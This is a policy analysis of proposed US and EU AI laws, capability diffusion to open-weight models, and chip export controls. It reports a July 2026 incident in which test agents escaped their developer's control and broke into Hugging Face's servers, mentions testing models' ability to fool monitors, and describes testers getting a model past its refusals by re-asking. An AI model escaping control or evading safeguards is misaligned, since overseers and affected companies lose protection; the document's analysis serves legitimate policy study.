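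| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Automatic for models trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new department is staffed and has made its rules | Congress, then the new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Fines and up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations; 10-year bans from the industry for others |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the developer's duties, or serious concern about a systemic risk | European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

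The Kill Switch bill's largest fine is $20 million, which is 20 times the maximum under SB 53, and it would apply every day. But that is about 9 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue at its October run rate. A company that cared only about money might pay the fine for a while, although defying an emergency order would presumably have other consequences.

Anthropic's draft would make stopping a model much harder. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could try to suspend the model. These limits would suit Anthropic, whose models the department took off the market in June without asking a judge. But people with no stake in the company want similar protections. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model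 while approving a rival's, and wants judicial review of any restriction.

Requiring a court order need not cause long delays, since a federal judge can issue a temporary one within hours. The burden of proof could matter more. Tests rarely establish that a catastrophe is both foreseeable and near, so a government that had to prove this would seldom stop a model. If developers instead had to prove that their models were safe, almost no model could go ahead, because tests cannot prove safety either. A workable law might let officials order a short pause on reasonable suspicion, then require stronger evidence to extend it.

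The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would at first give officials no such judgment to make. It would stop covered companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning advanced systems, and from deploying unreleased ones. Its threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it would cover more developers. The pause would probably also stop some safety work, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. It would last until the new department was fully staffed, so a hostile president or a Congress that underfunded the department could prolong it indefinitely.

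The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. CAISI, by contrast, can evaluate a model only if the developer invites it to. The maximum European fine for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. American developers sell in Europe, so the threat of having to withdraw a model there could change how they build models for customers at home. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to measure such an effect.

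### The Hugging Face intrusion under each proposal

The July 2026 intrusion is a hard test for all of these measures because it began inside a developer, during an evaluation. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to the series that OpenAI had shown to the government before its launch. The administration cleared that launch on July 8, the same day the agents in OpenAI's test reached the internet again. Three days later they were inside Hugging Face. Federal officials may have judged the public product correctly, since it had safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test, but their review did not cover the internal test where the intrusion began. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make such a review compulsory, but that still would not have covered the second model, a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

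Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill might not cover it. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The government could reasonably argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers, but Congress would do better to write that into the bill than to leave it to a court.

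The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, which excludes the prototype. The revenue test may exclude GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Broadband Breakfast, the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A model that had just gone on sale could not meet that test unless "system" included the older products it replaced. If it did not, the shutdown power would not cover any frontier model during its first months, when people know least about it.

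The parts of Anthropic's bill that apply before a stop order might have helped more. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer as well as its models, so they might have noticed that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without its usual monitoring. They would have to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists within 72 hours. The duty to report incidents is less promising, because the draft borrows language from California, where officials decided the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

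The damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion, but the draft's stop power depends on future risk rather than past harm. The Commerce Department could have argued that the same agents might attack a hospital or a power company next. A judge might have found that argument persuasive in late July, but by then OpenAI had begun to contain the agents itself.

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would clearly have prevented the intrusion, provided the pause had begun before OpenAI trained the two models. A pause that began in June might not have prevented it, because the Standard's account of the pause mentions training, modification and deployment, and testing an existing model inside the company may not count as any of these. The ban would also have stopped a lot of harmless work, so preventing this one intrusion is a poor measure of its overall value.

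The Commission's new powers began three weeks after the July break-in, so it could not have used them then. They could apply to a similar incident today if the model were on the European market. They would be harder to apply to a prototype because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

Late detection would have weakened all of these powers except the ban. OpenAI did not detect the intrusion until July 19 or 20, more than a week after it began, and no official could have ordered the company to stop something neither knew about. A 15-day reporting deadline, counted from detection, would have fallen in early August. The power to stop a model is much more useful against a continuing danger, such as a model that keeps escaping, than against an attack that ends before anyone notices it.

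### Rules on internal use

Critics of release reviews can cite the intrusion as proof that such reviews come too late. A model can cause harm while its developer is testing it or using it to write software. Strict reviews might even increase this risk. If approval took six months, the developer would have its most capable model to itself for longer and would have every reason to use it internally in the meantime.

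But a law can cover what happens inside the company. SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries that deal with internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues find that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose.

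They propose questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, the safeguards around it and the company's rules for staff. Examples include how long agents work without human direction, what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the model's ability to fool the software that monitors it. Specific answers would be hard to fake for long because an inspector could compare them with the company's logs.

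Companies have some good reasons to keep such answers private. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around them. Competitors could learn of a new model long before its release and might speed up their own work in response. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only short summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. This would protect the companies fairly well but leave the public dependent on a regulator, which would need more staff than CAISI appears to have.

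Even their proposal might not have covered the July test. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as writing code, doing research or evaluating other models. OpenAI's prototype was itself being evaluated, so it might not count. A safer definition would include any model that can run code or use a network, whatever the company uses it for. The monitoring that OpenAI has since asked California to require is closer to this definition, because it would apply during training and testing.

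A reporting rule alone would leave it to the company to act on what it found. Mackenzie Arnold, in a statement published by the legal research group LawAI, argued for a federal power to investigate serious incidents as well as more visibility into internal use. An investigator who didn't need the company's invitation would have been most useful in May and June, when OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs.

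## How fast capabilities spread beyond the developers a rule covers

Every measure discussed so far applies to companies that a law can name. If an inspector had stopped OpenAI's agents in May 2026, other people would probably still have been running models with similar hacking ability within a year, many of them outside any American regulator's authority. Capability diffusion, the spread of an ability from the first few developers to many others, reduces the share of capable actors a rule covers, even when every covered company obeys.

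A capability can spread when training gets cheaper, a developer releases a model's weights, someone trains a new model on an older one's answers, a thief copies the weights, or a foreign developer develops the same capability independently. Federal rules can control some of these routes much more than others.

### Cheaper training

Training costs fall because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar and better algorithms get more ability out of each operation (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

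Cheaper training lets more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and lets the richest developers get more performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). The richest developers therefore tend to reach dangerous abilities first, and everyone else reaches them later. This is a good reason to regulate the largest developers, since a rule covering only those few companies can catch most dangers when they first appear. But Pilz and colleagues expect such oversight to address the most severe risks only "for a time".

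Leading developers may also lose their advantage where extra performance stops being useful. A criminal who wants to break into a poorly protected clinic needs only a model good enough to do it, and a better one adds little.

A federal safety rule can do little to slow the spread of more efficient algorithms. They reach other developers through published papers and employees who change jobs, and a law requiring secrecy would also hold back American research. Export controls on chips affect the cost of hardware, but not the efficiency of the algorithms.

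### How long a compute threshold holds

Suppose a dangerous ability first requires C operations of training, another actor can afford B operations, and better algorithms divide the requirement by g every year. After t years the ability requires C/gᵗ operations. Setting that equal to B gives the time until the other actor catches up:

**years = ln(C/B) / ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. B can also be the threshold in a law, such as the 10^26 operations above which California's SB 53 applies. If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, the formula then gives the time until a developer could reproduce it with 10^26.

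| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a tenfold gap closes | Years until a hundredfold gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. The 3x row is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5x from the length of tasks that models can complete. That estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, but it infers the relationship between computation and ability from only two model families.

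*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compares individual models directly, a method it calls "quite unreliable", and finds yearly reductions of 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts published estimates at 3x to 60x. The 6x and 16x rows fall within that range. A tenfold gap could therefore last less than seven months or as long as two years, a range too wide for a legislature that wants to fix a number in a statute.

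The true figure may also depend on who trains the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, the transformer (a new design for language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more at larger scale. If that is right, small developers gain less from the same ideas and would take longer than the table suggests to reach the same capabilities while staying below a threshold.

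However, the formula assumes that B stays fixed. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.41x a year. With that growth included, a 3x annual efficiency gain closes a tenfold gap in 1.6 years rather than 2.1. If the other actor also spends more each year, it catches up even sooner.

Data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, suggest that current thresholds already miss some capable models. Epoch estimates that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is a seventeenth of SB 53's threshold and also below the 10^25 in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch estimates that GPT-5's training took about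 eleven times as many operations, but labels that figure speculative. Later developers can also learn from earlier models, so the comparison doesn't mean that anyone could have created Kimi K2.5's abilities from scratch with so little computation.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year. To keep covering the same abilities, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years with a 3x annual gain, or to about 1.5 × 10^21 with a 16x annual gain. At the lower of these thresholds, the rule would cover many harmless projects. *The Closing Window* notes that a threshold would become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

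### Gains made after training

A model can become more useful to an attacker without any more training if its user connects it to better tools, lets it work for longer or runs it again. A law based on the number of training operations does not account for these changes.

Government testers measured one such case by having Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If its true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 20 attempts has an 88 percent chance of at least one success. A real attacker would do worse against a well-defended company, because the simulation had no defenders who might notice repeated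 attempts.

A rule could avoid the problem by covering models based on what they can do in tests, as the federal cyber review does. Someone would then have to test each model with the tools an attacker would use, and retest it as those tools improve.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. After an open-weight release, users can download the model and run it wherever they like. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and installed it on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service.

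A court could order Hugging Face to delete the original file, but the order would not reach copies on private machines, and anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, refused a hacking task, AISI's testers only had to ask again a few times before it complied.

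A federal rule therefore has to act before release. It could require tests and bar a developer from publishing the weights of a model that fails them. But almost all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A ban on American releases would leave those models available and might push more American businesses toward them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the new voluntary federal review reportedly does not cover open models so far.

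The government has some influence over the use of open models through the companies that host them, because the best open models are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many users therefore rent access from a hosting company. Congress could require American hosts to monitor for misuse, much as closed developers do. That would not stop a foreign government or a criminal group with its own servers, and it would become less effective as smaller models gain the same capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of frontier models.

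### Copying, theft and foreign developers

Developers can also use distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. This is cheaper than developing the same abilities independently, and it does not require the stronger model's weights.

In late July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were illicitly distilling American models, and suggested that it might impose sanctions or stop American companies from using Chinese models. Within days, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models. The signatories included OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models. @IT also reports that developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's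 weights.

A federal rule could require American developers to check the identity of heavy users and look for suspicious patterns of questions. That might slow distillation, but a determined copier can spread its requests over many accounts. A ban on using the finished model would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, because criminals would ignore it.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than frontier American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If closed models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their answers has few examples of attacks to learn from. This explanation is unproven, but if it is correct, a rule that required strong safeguards would also slow the spread of the abilities those safeguards restrict.

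Theft is worse, because a thief gets the frontier model itself, with no lag. Leaks have the same result. In 2023, Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Federal rules are probably more useful against theft than against any other route, because the target is a company the rules can cover. Companies also have room to improve, since 11 of the 16 that signed the White House commitments scored zero for what they disclosed about protecting weights. But even good security might not stop a foreign intelligence service, and a successful theft may never become public.

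American safety rules have the least influence over independent development abroad. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. The federal government can make their work more expensive through chip controls and set conditions for selling models in the United States, but it cannot require a Chinese laboratory to test a model before releasing its weights.

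### The measured lag

Several organizations have measured the combined effect of these routes by estimating how many months the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

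AISI concentrated on hacking. In July 2026, it reported that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as models from February, and about as well on longer simulated attacks as one from November. It concluded that the leading open models it tested were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Later measurements fall in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking as of October 16. In September, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. The most recent figures, from the engineer Sebastian Raschka, are lags of mostly two to six months on the day an open model comes out, according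 to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a secondhand account of his project.

| Source | What it measured | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | July 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months | July 2026 |
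| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | General ability, on release day | Mostly 2–6 months | December 2026 |

These figures are less consistent than they look, because the lag depends on what is measured and when. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, while AISI put the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By December 3, that closed model was 93 days old and a better one had replaced it at the top. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest that users of open models will face until the next open release.

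Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. According to the post, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

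It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures for the gap in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's figure for the general gap rose slightly, and the two organizations use different tests. The evidence supports a lag of several months, but not a forecast that open models will soon catch up or that they will keep falling further behind.

### Restricting access or building resilience

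The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting access is brittle and that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from misuse, should come first. Restrictions are brittle because one failure can undo all of them. Bernardi and colleagues cite 29 organizations that had trained models with more computation than GPT-3 by 2024. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing or losing a dangerous model in a given year, there would be a 77 percent chance that at least one would do so. Even if 28 of them were perfectly secure, the last would still have a 5 percent chance, and more organizations keep reaching this scale. Encryption controls in the 1990s faced a similar problem because people could easily copy the software.

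Restrictions that work can also hinder legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of viruses might obstruct a student or a medical researcher as well as a terrorist. When Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help during the July attack, their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself.

Those who favor limits reply that a few months can make a large difference at the frontier. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. In the tests of Kimi K3 that July, the strongest American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On this view, the most dangerous abilities are the ones open models have not yet matched. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models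 could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in April that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks the open systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls this overstated and doubts that defenders can keep up. He told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

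Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, treats the delay before an AI capability spreads as time for society to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues develop a similar idea in detail, dividing the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider consequences. Safety tests and release limits act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three.

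Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details off the internet, and less likely to succeed by training staff and requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can reduce what the stolen information is worth. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or who made it, so they still work after an open-weight release.

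This makes the two sides more compatible than they first appear. A four-month limit on access is weak protection by itself, but it gives people time to install protections that last longer. The remaining disagreement is mostly about priorities. Money and senators' time spent on licensing frontier models can't be spent on securing water companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor would put the water companies first. They have the better argument on hacking, because the measured lag is short and many of the defenses also work against criminals who don't use AI. Their argument is weaker for capabilities against which no good defense exists.

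### What has to happen during the delay

A rule that holds back a capability for six months reduces harm only if someone uses that time to fix the vulnerabilities it exploits. Otherwise, most of the attacks still happen six months later.

Imagine 1,000 hospitals with a software flaw that only a new frontier model can find. The table shows how many would still be exposed by the time criminals could find the flaw too.

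| Share of exposed hospitals that repair the flaw each month | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 656 | 478 |
| 30 percent | 240 | 82 |

Four months of fast repairs leave fewer hospitals exposed than seven months of slow ones. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a federal program to help hospitals install updates could protect more hospitals than a rule that adds three months to the delay. The program and the rule also reinforce each other, because extra months help most when repairs are fast.

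The developer must first discover what its model can do, since an ability nobody has noticed can spread before anyone prepares for it. It must then tell the people who can respond. Pilz and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for sharing this information between governments and the largest developers, which would have to evaluate the risks of an ability spreading. Defenders then need access to a model good enough to find the flaws and enough staff to repair them. Finally, the repairs have to reach the computers that people use.

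In October 2026, Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on Firefox from security repairs that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The attacks worked on six releases, needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw is, so users are exposed from publication until they install the update, however far open models are behind the frontier. Software makers can shorten that period themselves by keeping a repair private until the update is ready or by sending updates out faster.

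Defenders can do much less in a few months against biological threats. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but vaccines and the screening of DNA orders take far longer to put in place, so that work has to begin before any model has dangerous biological abilities. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers so heavily that even a better model would not give defenders an adequate answer. They want governments to watch for such abilities and prepare to restrict their spread.

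## Export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips are the strongest binding federal rules on who can build advanced AI. They are meant to keep China and some other countries short of the computing power that frontier models need, and they set no safety standard. Chips are easier to control than algorithms or model weights because they are physical objects. One American company, Nvidia, also accounts for as much as two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Chip exports should therefore be where federal law can most easily slow the spread of AI capabilities, if it can do so at all.

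### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export license based mainly on their total processing performance, a score that rises with the number of operations a chip can do per second, and their performance density, which relates that score to the chip's size. A seller needs a license to send a chip that exceeds the limits, or a server containing one, to China. The seller also needs a license for sales in most other countries if the buyer's parent company is headquartered in China.

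BIS can approve a license application, refuse it or attach conditions. It normally refuses applications subject to a "presumption of denial" and weighs each one that is subject to case-by-case review. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a license to send that company American technology.

Scarce chips should delay training. Suppose the controls halve the computation a Chinese developer can use, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The developer then reaches that ability about seven and a half months late (ln 2 / ln 3 years). If algorithms improve sixteenfold a year, the delay is only three months.

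A shortage of chips limits the use of AI models more directly. Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so a developer with half as many chips can serve about half as many customers or run half as many agents. A shortage could therefore hinder a government that wants to run thousands of hacking agents at once, even if it already has a capable enough model.

### From the 2022 rules to the H200 decision

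BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 to slow China's military modernization. They covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did arithmetic roughly as fast as the restricted A100 and H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year. In October 2023, BIS closed this gap by testing for performance density instead of link speed, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

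Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but very fast memory. Fast memory matters a great deal for running a trained model, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for that work. Chinese customers bought roughly 1.5 million H20s. The October 2023 rule therefore limited training models much more than running them.

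President Biden tried to extend licensing worldwide in January 2025. His AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Trump's Commerce Department had required licenses for the H20 chip in April. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

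In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 percent fee going to the government. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the H200's level. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

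By May 2026, the department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, but none had arrived. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia has since stopped the shipments.

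Forkast reports that US-approved sales to ten Chinese companies stalled because they also needed clearance from Chinese regulators. For part of 2026, those regulators may therefore have kept more H200s out of China than US export controls did.

### Rented chips and the defense bill

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

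The interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The limit applies to one data center or to linked centers that share work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule exempts recommender systems, such as the ones online shops use.

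That threshold is low enough to interfere with training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 chips would take more than seven months to match Kimi K2.5's estimated training run and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. But a company could apparently rent 750 chips from each of several unlinked data centers without triggering the license requirement. That arrangement would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly, but it would work for running a finished one.

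Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask who a data center's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licenses, although American companies operating there can report monthly instead.

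A court may strike down the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that computing services were not subject to its regulations, and had asked Congress for authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting out such access, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice.

Congress could settle the question in the 2027 defense bill, though its leaders had not published the final text by December 4. As Eastland describes them, the three chip bills they agreed to include would do the following:

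- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including equipment from Dutch and Japanese companies, after a period of negotiation with allies.

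Lau and colleagues describe a revised Overwatch Act that would make the ban on sales and remote access permanent, so the bill's effect depends on its final wording. None of the accounts shows that the bill would end sales of the H200. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tracking software.

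### Smuggling and enforcement

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do arithmetic at the same speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the 879,000 H200s that the US government approved in about six months would have added more than the central estimate.

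Epoch used two methods to reach its estimate. The first started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each sold a year, and added an allowance for buyers who do not use vendors, which gave 700,000. Epoch then combined the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the one based on documented cases.

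Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If all the alleged smuggling happened, the true figure would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the total, and 2.8 million if they had found 10 percent. Two cases also make up 89 percent of the documented amount, and neither is proven. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

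Other estimates are similar but not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) put its median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk used that figure in its cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch based its vendor calculation on the CNAS method. Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show which chips were involved.

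The government can act slowly, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

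BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 23, 2026, about 17 months later. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) recounts that lawmakers had by then taken notice of news reports about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established that the company diverted chips, and Megaspeed denies it.

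Weak enforcement has several causes. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its responsibilities grew. Inspections can also fail. In *Written Testimony* to the House Science Committee, Allen relays a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other equipment. Location tracking might make this harder.

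### Did the controls reduce China's computing power?

Export controls have probably reduced China's access to AI chips. According to Epoch AI, black-market chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay that much if they could buy all they wanted legally. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates of where China's computing power comes from.

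| Source | H100-equivalents, median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst started from the needs of Chinese AI models instead and got nearly the same total, but ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within a factor of ten. It also cannot show how large the reduction was, because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would otherwise have bought. The controls removed about 53 percent if the companies would have had 6 million H100-equivalents, but only 20 percent if they would have had 3.5 million.

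Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of the total, so the controls have been widely bypassed. Renting accounted for more of this than smuggling and was mostly legal in practice until November 2026, so a gap in the rule's wording weakened the controls more than crime did.

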